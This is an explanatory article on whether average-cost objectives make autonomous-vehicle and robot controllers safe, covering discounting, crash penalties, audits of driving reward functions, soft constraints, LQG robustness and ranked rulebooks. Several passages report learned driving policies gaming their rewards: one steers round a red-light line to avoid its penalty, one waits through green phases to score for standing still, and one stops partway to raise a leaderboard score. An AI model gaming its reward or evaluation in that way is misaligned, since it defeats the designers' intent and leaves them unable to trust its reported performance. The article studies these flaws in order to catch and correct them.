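# Is minimising average cost enough for controllers of autonomous vehicles and robots that must avoid obstacles?

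## Average cost, constraints and failure

A controller is a rule that turns a machine's current state into a command. In a self-driving car, it uses position, speed and surroundings to set steering, throttle and braking. In a robot arm, it sets the torque at each joint. Engineers commonly design a controller by defining a cost, a number that grows with delay, effort or deviation from a planned path, and then searching for the rule with the lowest average cost. But a vehicle must avoid obstacles on every trip, and a controller with a low average cost may still cause an occasional collision. Researchers have worked on this problem in control engineering, which developed around physical machinery, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

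### The car and the obstacle

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s², and its controller issues a new command ten times a second. Two numbers describe the situation well enough for now, the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. Together they make up the *state*. The command, or *action*, is an acceleration *a*, which cannot go below −6. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action, and here school mechanics supplies them:

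$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.1\,v_t - 0.005\,a_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,a_t$$

One step of full braking from 20 m/s reduces the speed to 19.4 m/s and covers 1.97 m of road. On a real road, the surface may be wet or the brakes worn, so the next state is partly random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the two customary ways to model this. Control engineers add a disturbance to a fixed function of state and action, while reinforcement learning researchers treat the next state as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the state and action. A controller, the rule that picks an action in each state, is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning.

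The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur. For this car it is every state with *d* at or below zero, and on a road with edges it would also include every state with a wheel off the tarmac. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls a controller safe for a starting state if the trajectory from that state never enters the failure set. In some states outside the set, such as 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the car can no longer avoid failure. The states from which it still can form the viability kernel.

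The last element is the cost per step, *c*(*s*, *a*), a number the designer assigns to each pair of state and action. For the car, it might be a small penalty for every tenth of a second on the road plus a penalty for harsh braking. The cost need not depend on *d*.

### What the average is taken over

"Average cost" can mean an average over time, which is the cost per step during one long drive. It can also mean an average over random outcomes, which is the expected cost of a drive when weather, sensor noise and other traffic vary between drives. Most formulas in use combine the two. In these formulas, 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes and the sum is over time.

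The finite-horizon cost adds up *N* steps and a final charge that depends on where the system ends:

$$J_N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t,a_t) + c_N(s_N)\right]$$

It is a total, but with *N* fixed, dividing by *N* changes no ranking between policies. The discounted cost runs for ever and shrinks each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum finite as long as the cost per step is bounded:

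$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

The long-run average also runs for ever and weighs all steps equally:

$$J_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the discounted and long-run versions nearly agree after rescaling when γ is close to 1, and the discounted version is far easier to compute with, which explains much of its popularity.

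The choice of criterion can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore, gives an example with three options. The first yields a reward of 2 a step after a short delay, the second 10 a step after a longer delay, and the third 11 a step after a slightly longer one still. Over five steps, the first option is best because it earns 6 and the others earn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second is best, with a total of 59.0 compared with 58.5 for the third. The third has the highest long-run average reward.

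The differences matter more for collisions than for fuel. At ten commands a second, a crash five seconds ahead counts at about half a percent of its full penalty with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and about 60 percent with γ = 0.99. If a car crashes once, with a penalty of 10,000, and then drives on, the crash adds 10,000/*N* to the average cost of the first *N* steps. This goes to zero as *N* grows, so only crashes that keep recurring affect the long-run average.

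Discounting can even make it optimal for a robot never to complete its task. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5 and a cost per step that rises from 1 at position 0 to 5 at position 4. Walking to the goal costs a total of 15, while waiting at position 0 costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, their formula gives a cost of 10 for waiting and 11.4 for walking, so the optimal policy is to wait forever. At γ = 0.95, walking has the lower cost. They call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and would prefer engineers to optimise physical quantities such as time and energy directly.

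### Cost and reward

Control engineers minimise cost, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise reward. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the two as equivalent when reward is defined as negative cost. Georgiev and colleagues prove this equivalence for every cost that is linear in the sequence of per-step costs, which includes all three formulas above. Any result or defect found in one formulation therefore applies to the other.

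Reinforcement learning and control engineering differ more in their habits than in their mathematics. As Vernade and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without doing damage, and its practitioners treat good control as nearly the same as optimal control. Control engineers work on physical systems, put stability and safety first, and define safety as satisfying the system's constraints.

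### Three ways to obtain a controller

The *linear-quadratic regulator* is the classical controller designed from a cost alone. It assumes linear dynamics, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *As*ₜ + *Ba*ₜ, and a cost per step of *s*ᵀ*Qs* + *a*ᵀ*Ra*, where the matrices *Q* and *R* set the penalties for being away from the target and for effort. The optimal policy is linear, *a* = *Ks*, and its total cost from state *s* is *s*ᵀ*Ps*, where *P* solves a Riccati equation. Under this policy the remaining cost falls at every step by exactly that step's cost, so, as Vernade and colleagues point out, the calculation that gives the optimum also shows that the system is stable. However, the formulation cannot represent an obstacle. Suppose the car's obstacle is 52 m away and the designer sets the target 2 m short of it, with a cost per step of 0.01 times the squared distance from the target plus the squared acceleration. The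 optimal regulator never brakes harder than about 4 m/s². With no obstacle, it would carry the car some 8 m past the target before turning back, so the car strikes the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it in 33 m. The regulator is still stable and optimal, because its cost penalises a metre beyond the target no more than a metre short of it.

At each step, a controller using *model predictive control* measures the state, uses a model of the dynamics to find the sequence of actions with the lowest cost over a short horizon, and executes only the first action. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) includes constraints as a standard part of the optimisation problem: the planned states must obey the dynamics, keep out of prohibited regions and respect the limits of the actuators. For the car,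 "*d* stays above half a metre" can be added as another constraint. The controller must solve this problem ten times a second, which takes a lot of computation, and the constraints are guaranteed to hold only to the extent that the model is accurate.

*Reinforcement learning* does the optimisation before deployment. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network. A program runs the policy, mostly in simulation, records states, actions and costs, and adjusts the parameters to lower the expected cost. This requires no explicit model of the dynamics, and the finished policy computes its commands quickly. Reiter and colleagues compare the two methods in a table, which they present as a simplification, and rate constraint handling as inherent to model predictive control but hard to achieve in reinforcement learning. There are exceptions, but the basic learning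 procedure improves only a single number, the expected cost, so whatever the designer wants from the policy has to be expressed through that number.

### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* is a condition that must hold at every moment, even if performance suffers. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a function of state, action and disturbance that must stay at or below zero at all times. For the car, with a margin of half a metre, the function is 0.5 − *d*. A *soft constraint* allows a violation of up to ε, so that 0.5 − *d* ≤ ε, but the cost includes a penalty that is zero only when ε is zero. The paper places the chance constraint, which must hold with at least a stated probability, between the two.

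They observe that, in practice, limits on the action are typically hard while limits on the state may be soft. This is uncomfortable for a vehicle, because the brakes enforce the limit of 6 m/s² by themselves, but only the controller enforces the clearance from the obstacle. Designers may be tempted to relax the clearance because a planner with only hard constraints returns no command when no plan satisfies them.

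In *Optimization-Based Motion Planning and Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Driving and Racing*, Reiter (2024) formulates driving as an optimisation problem in which physical limits and the obstacle-free space are constraints, while travel time, energy and comfort are objectives. In theory, an infinite cost in forbidden states could replace the constraints, because any policy with a chance of entering those states would have an infinite expected cost. Numerical solvers typically use explicit constraints instead. The difficulty starts when a designer gives failure a finite penalty. Massiani and colleagues describe this as common practice in reinforcement learning, with the size of the penalty treated as a rule of thumb.

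### A cheaper policy that crashes

Take two policies for the same route. Under policy A a trip costs 10, in whatever units combine time, energy and comfort, and the car never crashes. Policy B drives faster and leaves smaller gaps. A trip under B costs 8, but one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, which the designer has priced at 10,000. The average cost of B is

$$8 + \frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000} = 8.1$$

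and B wins easily. Over a million trips it comes out 1.9 million units cheaper than A, with about ten crashes included in the bill. An optimiser that returns B has made no error; B is the correct answer to the problem as the designer wrote it.

The ranking reverses when 8 plus the crash penalty divided by 100,000 exceeds 10, which requires a penalty above 200,000. In general, the penalty must exceed the saving per trip divided by the probability of a crash, so rarer crashes need larger penalties to rule them out. If B crashed only once in ten million trips, with the same saving, the penalty would have to exceed 20 million. The designer seldom knows either the saving or the probability in advance.

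Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make the same argument about a car learning to overtake. The reward is between −1 and 1 for ordinary manoeuvres and −*r* for an accident. Accidents happen with probability *p*, so they contribute only −*pr* to the expected reward. If this term is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a defensive one. To keep the probability of an accident to one in a billion, *r* must be far larger than a billion.

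A second problem with a large enough crash penalty is that it makes average cost hard to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the reward grows roughly as *pr*², where *p* is the probability of a crash and *r* is the penalty. For policy B with a penalty of 200,000, the standard deviation is about 630 per trip, while the policies differ by only 2. Estimating B's average cost with a standard error of 1 would take some 400,000 trips. After 1,000 trips, there is a 99 percent chance of having seen no crash, in which case B's measured average cost is 8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose leaving comfort and strategy to learning and placing hard constraints in a trajectory planner that training does not alter.

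The example proves that the policy with the lowest average cost can be unsafe, but not that it must be. If B had saved nothing, or if the designer had set the cost of a crash at 300,000, minimising the average would have selected A without any constraint. The wider question is under what conditions the policy with the lowest average cost also never enters the failure set. Massiani and colleagues ask for which penalties the optimal controllers of the penalised problem also solve the constrained one, but the conditions can also involve the dynamics, the discount factor and the rest of the cost. The system must start in a state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, since otherwise no choice of cost could help. Where the dynamics are random, "never" has to mean with probability one.

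## Checking what a cost function permits

An engineer can test a cost function before optimising with it by choosing a few trips that almost everyone would rank in the same order, calculating the cost of each, and checking whether the costs give the same ranking. If they don't, a better optimiser will not help. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They used rewards instead of costs, so higher is better, and the sum of the rewards over one trip is its *return*.

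Their sample was 19 publications, including every paper on the subject they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a trip, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers. The calculations below can be done for nine of the ten reward functions. In the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible.

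### A crash halfway or a parked car

A trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination should have a lower return than one in which it never leaves its parking space, because hardly anyone would choose the crash.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that many later researchers use, defines a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in another lane, and 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues give the crashing car 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then subtract 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501. The parked car gets 0. The penalty for wrecking the car is too small to affect this comparison, since it equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress.

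Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. In most of the seven, the reward for ordinary driving was so large that the collision penalty made little difference. One gave 60 points every tenth of a second at 60 km/h and deducted 100 for hitting a pedestrian, a loss the car could make up in under 0.2 seconds at that speed. Another favoured the crash because the parked car lost about 3,700 points before the time limit, mainly for deviating from the desired speed by standing still. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

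### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

The other two rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, with a successful trip above the parked car and the parked car above the crash. They could still be far too lenient. To find out, suppose a policy completes a trip with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway, and look for the *p* at which its expected return equals that of the parked car:

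$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

At this *indifference point* there are *p*/(1−*p*) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself adds half a trip of driving. With trips of length *L*, the distance driven per collision is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

A policy that crashes less often than this has a higher return than a parked car, no matter how dangerous the policy is by other standards.

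One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection, a path of about 20 m. It gives 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. The returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put until time runs out and −10.1 for a collision, so *p* is 0.835. This means about five successful crossings per collision, or one collision every 110 m.

The stricter reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 times the sum of 0.5 and the squared speed in m/s. At the system's average speed on an assumed 40 m path, a crash has a return of about −2,342, compared with −120 for staying parked and −31 for success. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash, but its final result matches −2,342.) Driving therefore has the same average return as staying parked if there are 25 successful trips per crash, or one collision per 1.02 km. Even this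 rate depends on the two-minute time limit, because waiting loses 1 point a second. Without the limit, a car stuck behind an obstacle for 39 minutes would lose as much as by crashing.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human drivers. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds have the most police-reported collisions per kilometre of any age group in the United States, and the researchers multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would still have been worth deploying. The comparison is rough, since police reports miss minor collisions and some of the path lengths are guesses, but these errors could not plausibly account for a factor of 2,000.

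The calculation becomes very simple for a reward of 1 point per metre. Let the trip be 1 km long, with a crash at the halfway point and a collision penalty *P*. Success returns 1,000, the crash 500 − *P* and the parked car 0, so

$$p = \frac{P-500}{P+500}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{P-500}{1000} + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{P}{1000}$$

Each kilometre driven adds 1,000 points and each collision subtracts *P*, so driving and parking tie at *P*/1000 km per collision, whatever the length of the trip. With a penalty of 100, a car that collides every 100 m breaks even. If the designer wants parking to score higher unless the car can drive a million kilometres per collision, *P* has to be a billion. This brings back the difficulty that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identified, because at the break-even rate the return of a 1 km trip has a standard deviation of about a million points, while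 the distance driven adds only a thousand.

### Later rewards

The ten rewards date from 2017 to 2020 and come from research prototypes, so they don't show what companies put on the road. There seems to be no comparable calculation across later rewards. The closest work is a survey of older and newer research, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024). It found that most designs add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no priority among them. Researchers set the collision penalty by hand, and in the simplest designs a light bump gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm and colleagues did not compute indifference points, and the only method they found for validating a reward was the manual one of Knox and colleagues.

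Anyone can check a single reward with simple arithmetic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. If the crash ends the trip, the car scores less than a parked car, as it should, but three arrivals offset four crashes. In that simulator, the car may also continue after a collision. A car that hits something once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than a parked car. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, two arrivals offset five collisions with vehicles.

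*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) cites the audit but uses a reward that fails the audit's simplest comparison. The car earns up to 100 points for the share of the route it completes, and a collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores 49, while a parked car scores 0.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a similarly lenient reward to train a policy in simulated traffic made up largely of copies of itself. The car gains 0.25 points per waypoint, with waypoints about five seconds apart, and loses at most 3 points for a collision at 20 m/s. At that speed it gains 2.5 points per kilometre, ignoring some small terms, so driving with one collision every 1.2 km scores the same as staying parked. This reward is hardly stricter than the one in LeTS-Drive (2019).

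Policies trained on such rewards can nevertheless drive much better than the indifference point requires. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. CaRL had about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as Roach, an older system with a more complicated reward, although CaRL also had thirty times as much training data. A trained policy can do this well because it has more options than crashing and parking. If it can finish the route without hitting anything, crashing halfway forfeits the other half of the reward and gains nothing. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision likewise removes all credit for what would have followed, and it sets the return of a 3.2-second stretch of driving to −5.

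The indifference point matters when safety and progress conflict, as in fog, at a blocked lane or at a gap that may be too small. In those situations, a reward that gives 49 points for completing half a route and then crashing, and nothing for waiting, favours going ahead. The indifference point does not predict the crash rate. How large a penalty must be to rule out every avoidable crash is a separate problem.

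### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

A very large crash penalty can stop a policy from learning to drive. At the start of training, the policy crashes constantly. If each crash deducts a billion points, parking scores better than driving, so the policy learns to stay parked and gathers no experience from which to improve. Jaeger and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the penalty small.

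Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can discourage driving, but they reject a small penalty as the solution. Whether a given penalty discourages driving depends on how good the current policy is, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too lenient for a competent driver. The reward should define the task, which does not change as the policy improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or specifying the true penalty but training with a smaller one that rises to it. Some constrained training methods adjust such a weight automatically.

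They are right by definition, though they ran no experiment and listed one as future work. A car can also get stuck in place without a heavy penalty. When Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy on Roach's reward with four times as much data per update, it stopped driving on many routes, and its benchmark score fell from 34 to 2. A stationary car earned points for being in a good position and facing the right way.

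Standing still can even win an evaluation. CARLA's public leaderboard scored a policy by the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this encourages. If infractions multiply the score by *I* for each kilometre driven, a car that stops after a fraction *x* of a route of *L* km can expect

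$$100\,x\,I^{\,xL}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \quad x = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

The best plan for their own policy, with *I* = 0.43 and routes of 10.3 km, was to stop after 11.5 percent of the route. When they made it stop after 1.5 km, its score on the validation routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although it drove no better. They proposed multiplying by *I* once, whatever the distance, so that the score always rises with progress. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports this version of the score on long routes. The leaderboard has also changed its formula to reward finishing the route, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

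### Missing terms and loopholes

Comparing whole trips shows that a reward is wrong, but not always why. One common fault is that the reward has no term for an outcome, so it doesn't penalise any amount of it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for progress that leaves out the passengers' experience, so the policy has no reason to avoid harsh acceleration and jerks. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards have no term for comfort.

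Sisask and colleagues saw the effect with stop signs. Their map did not distinguish stop lines from yield lines, and they did not want the car to halt at every yield line, so they set no penalty for crossing either. They later watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 percent, the car had no other vehicle to respond to. In 24 percent, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the other 14 percent, it drove through and created a dangerous situation.

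A cost function can also include a term for a harm but measure slightly the wrong thing. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used for training, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the simulator penalised the car for touching the line. The policy sometimes steered the car into the oncoming lane and round the end of the line, avoiding the penalty. They attribute about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA to this behaviour. Someone auditing a reward should therefore ask, for each harm, which term covers it and how a car could cause it without triggering that term.

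Abouelazm and colleagues object that nobody can do this by hand for a task as complex as driving. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of it by turning the reward into a small state machine, which a verification program examines together with a model of the vehicle. The program can check, for instance, whether other rewards could offset the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and it returns a counterexample if they can. The designer can then repair the reward before training starts. The check covers only what is in the model, so it misses any harm the designer didn't think of.

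### Rewarding habits instead of outcomes

Collisions and arrivals are rare in early training, so designers add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. The shaped rewards favoured habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. A good driver would break each of these habits in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

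Under the Roach reward, the car scored at every time step for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green phase for the next red light, when it would score for standing still.

Adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from state *s* to state *s*′ cannot change which policy is best. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that is zero when the trip ends. In the discounted sum, each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ at the starting state, and that is the same for every policy. For the car, Φ could be low in states where a collision is close, so that the learner gets an early warning without changing the task.

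Few designers take this precaution. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or guaranteed that they were harmless, and only one, the paper on the racing game, discussed their undesirable consequences. The habit has persisted. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a time gap to the car ahead, penalties for jerky steering, and a bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect.

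Reward shaping can still help. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the most complete set of risk terms gave a collision rate of 38.8 percent in dense simulated traffic, which is far from safe but lower than the 61.9 percent for a simpler reward. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a penalty for collisions with a continuous term for danger, such as a short time to collision. That is compatible with Knox and colleagues' criticism, provided the designer states the true reward separately and judges the finished policy by it.

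### Squared errors and obstacles

Costs in control engineering often have a simpler form, the average squared distance from a planned path. A brief failure can add little to this average. Suppose one policy keeps a vehicle 0.2 m from the centre of its lane throughout a ten-minute drive. Another keeps it exactly on the centre except for one second, when it is 2 m away and outside its lane. The mean squared error is 0.04 m² for the first policy and 2² × 1/600, or about 0.007 m², for the second, so the policy that leaves the lane has a sixth of the cost.

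Raising the weight on the error does not help, because it multiplies both figures equally. The designer could minimise the largest error instead of the average, or raise the error to a power much higher than two, but then the standard solution for the linear-quadratic regulator would no longer apply.

A quadratic cost has another limitation, which no choice of weights can repair. Let an obstacle stand in the middle of the road, and let *y* be the car's sideways position. At *y* = 0 the car hits the obstacle, while at *y* = −2 and *y* = 2 it passes safely on one side or the other. A quadratic cost is a bowl, *c*(*y*) = α(*y* − *y*₀)² with α above zero, and for every choice of the lowest point *y*₀,

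$$c(0) = \frac{c(-2) + c(2)}{2} - 4\alpha$$

The collision always costs less than the average of the two safe positions, so at least one safe position must cost more than the collision. If the designer aims for the right-hand gap by setting *y*₀ = 2, the collision costs 4α and the left-hand gap costs 16α. Making α negative pushes the car away from the obstacle, but the cost then keeps falling with distance, so the car lowers its cost by leaving the road.

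The designer can still use a quadratic cost by first choosing which side of the obstacle to pass and then making the car track a path on that side. The decision that avoids the obstacle then comes from outside the cost, and a disturbance can still push the car off the path. Reinforcement learning rewards can take any shape, so they do not have this limitation.

### Noisy measurements and model errors

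The cost may also leave out errors in the designer's model. The linear-quadratic regulator is designed for exact measurements of the state. When sensors are noisy, the controller with the lowest expected quadratic cost estimates the state with a Kalman filter, then applies the regulator to the estimate. Engineers call this combination a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

With exact measurements, the regulator tolerates large model errors. A system with one input stays stable as long as the real effect of a command is more than half the modelled effect. This tolerance is the *gain margin*. The *phase margin*, a similar allowance for delay expressed as an angle, is at least 60 degrees. Engineers knew these guarantees well by the late 1970s, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the LQG controller has no guaranteed margins.

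His proof is a single example with two state variables. Let *q* be the weight on errors in the state, σ the strength of the disturbances, and *m* the real effect of a command divided by its modelled effect, so that *m* = 1 when the model is right. The system can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,d f > 0, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

It therefore becomes unstable once *m* exceeds 1 + 1/(*df*). With *q* = σ = 1, that happens when commands are about 6 percent more effective than modelled. With *q* = σ = 1,000, an error of 0.1 percent is enough. In a numerical note on the example, *doyle counterexample*, the phase margin for *q* = σ = 1 is 9 degrees, compared with 62 degrees when the controller has the exact state.

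The controller in the example is optimal for its cost at every value of *q* and σ. The expected cost averages over the disturbances and sensor noise in the model but does not account for errors in the model itself, so minimising it does not favour controllers that tolerate those errors. Many LQG controllers do have good margins, but Doyle argued that the designer has to check each one. He suggested designing the filter for additional, fictitious noise, which sacrifices some optimality for a larger margin.

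## Deciding which requirements are constraints and how strict

A car should avoid collisions, keep to its lane, obey the speed limit, arrive soon and spare its passengers hard braking. Sometimes it cannot do all of these at once, so the designer has to decide which requirements the car may trade against one another. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) relates this decision to the distinction between consequentialist and deontological ethics. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Minimising a cost is consequentialist because any harm becomes acceptable if it reduces other costs enough. Deontologists hold that some rules must be followed whatever the results. A constraint works like such a rule, since the optimiser discards every option that breaks it before comparing costs.

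Gerdes and Thornton would make collision avoidance a constraint. A designer could instead penalise a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn, but penalties that differ this much can make the optimisation numerically unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Such a penalty would also misstate the aim, because it implies that enough smooth steering could make up for hitting a pedestrian.

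They would have the constraint forbid collisions rather than injuries, because a car's sensors cannot predict injuries well. Minimising expected injury can also penalise people for wearing helmets. In an example they take from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet.

They argue that traffic laws fit better as costs than as constraints. Human drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked car, and most exceed the speed limit a little. A car that treated every traffic law as absolute would often hold up the traffic behind it.

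### Crossing a lane line to pass an obstacle

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane, keeping collision avoidance as a hard constraint throughout. When both lane boundaries are also hard constraints, the car brakes to a stop and stays there, making the obstacle longer for the drivers behind. When the boundaries are soft, the car can pass on the left if the designer has set a low penalty for crossing the centre line, or use the shoulder if the oncoming lane is too dangerous.

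Suppose a car must cross the centre line to pass an obstacle, and its controller assigns a cost of 1 to each second of waiting and 30 to crossing the line. The car then crosses if it expects to wait more than 30 seconds, provided the collision constraint allows it. If passing takes 8 seconds and 40 m of road, an oncoming car at 20 m/s covers 160 m in that time, so the constraint allows the first car to pass only if it can see at least 200 m of empty lane. On a bend where it can see only 150 m, it must wait, however high the waiting cost.

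Every added constraint makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all. If a load falls off a lorry 25 m ahead of the car, which needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s, the car must either hit the load or leave its lane. If hard constraints forbid both, the planning problem has no solution. Gerdes and Thornton instead let the planner break constraints at a very high penalty, so the car obeys them all until they conflict, and then the penalties determine which it breaks. The penalty is highest for hitting pedestrians and cyclists, lower for hitting vehicles and lower still for hitting other objects.

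### Ranked rules

A designer can also rank the requirements by importance instead of giving them numerical weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes such a system, used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function *r*(*x*) that measures how badly a possible outcome *x* violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* is a ranked set of such rules. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better.

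When the rules form a single ordered list, this is the *lexicographic* order. Dictionaries use the same order, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The planner keeps the outcomes that violate the top rule least, then chooses among them by the next rule, and so on. In the fallen-load example, "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a double line", so the car crosses the line if the other lane is empty. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes such choices as picking the "lesser evil".

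Because each rule measures a degree of violation, a controller can still use a rulebook to choose when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues advise against a speed-limit rule that scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it. A better rule measures how long the car exceeds the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed does so as briefly as possible. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person.

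The order in which rules are ranked can affect what the car does. When Censi and colleagues ranked lane keeping above clearance, their planner kept the car in its lane and passed close to a parked vehicle. When they swapped the two rules, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. The right order can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

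Some orderings are much harder to defend. In another test, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. It could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The planner was then given a higher priority for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than for avoiding those caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues conclude that such priorities should come from regulations that follow a public debate, not from engineers. nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, and they expected to need about 200, in a dozen ranked groups, to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore.

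### Can a weighted sum reproduce a ranking?

A single cost can reproduce a ranking of rules exactly if each rule is either kept or broken. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) does this by making the reward for keeping a rule larger than the rewards for all lower rules combined. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the rule with weight 8 outweighs the three below it combined, since they total 7. With 15 rules, the top weight is 16,384.

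Weights don't guarantee that the higher rule takes priority when violations vary in degree. Suppose the higher rule has a weight of 1,000, the lower rule has a weight of 1, and a car can violate the lower rule by up to 100 units. Those 100 units then outweigh any difference of less than 0.1 on the higher rule. Increasing the higher rule's weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) proves that any two options are ranked correctly once the weights are far enough apart, but how far depends on the two options.

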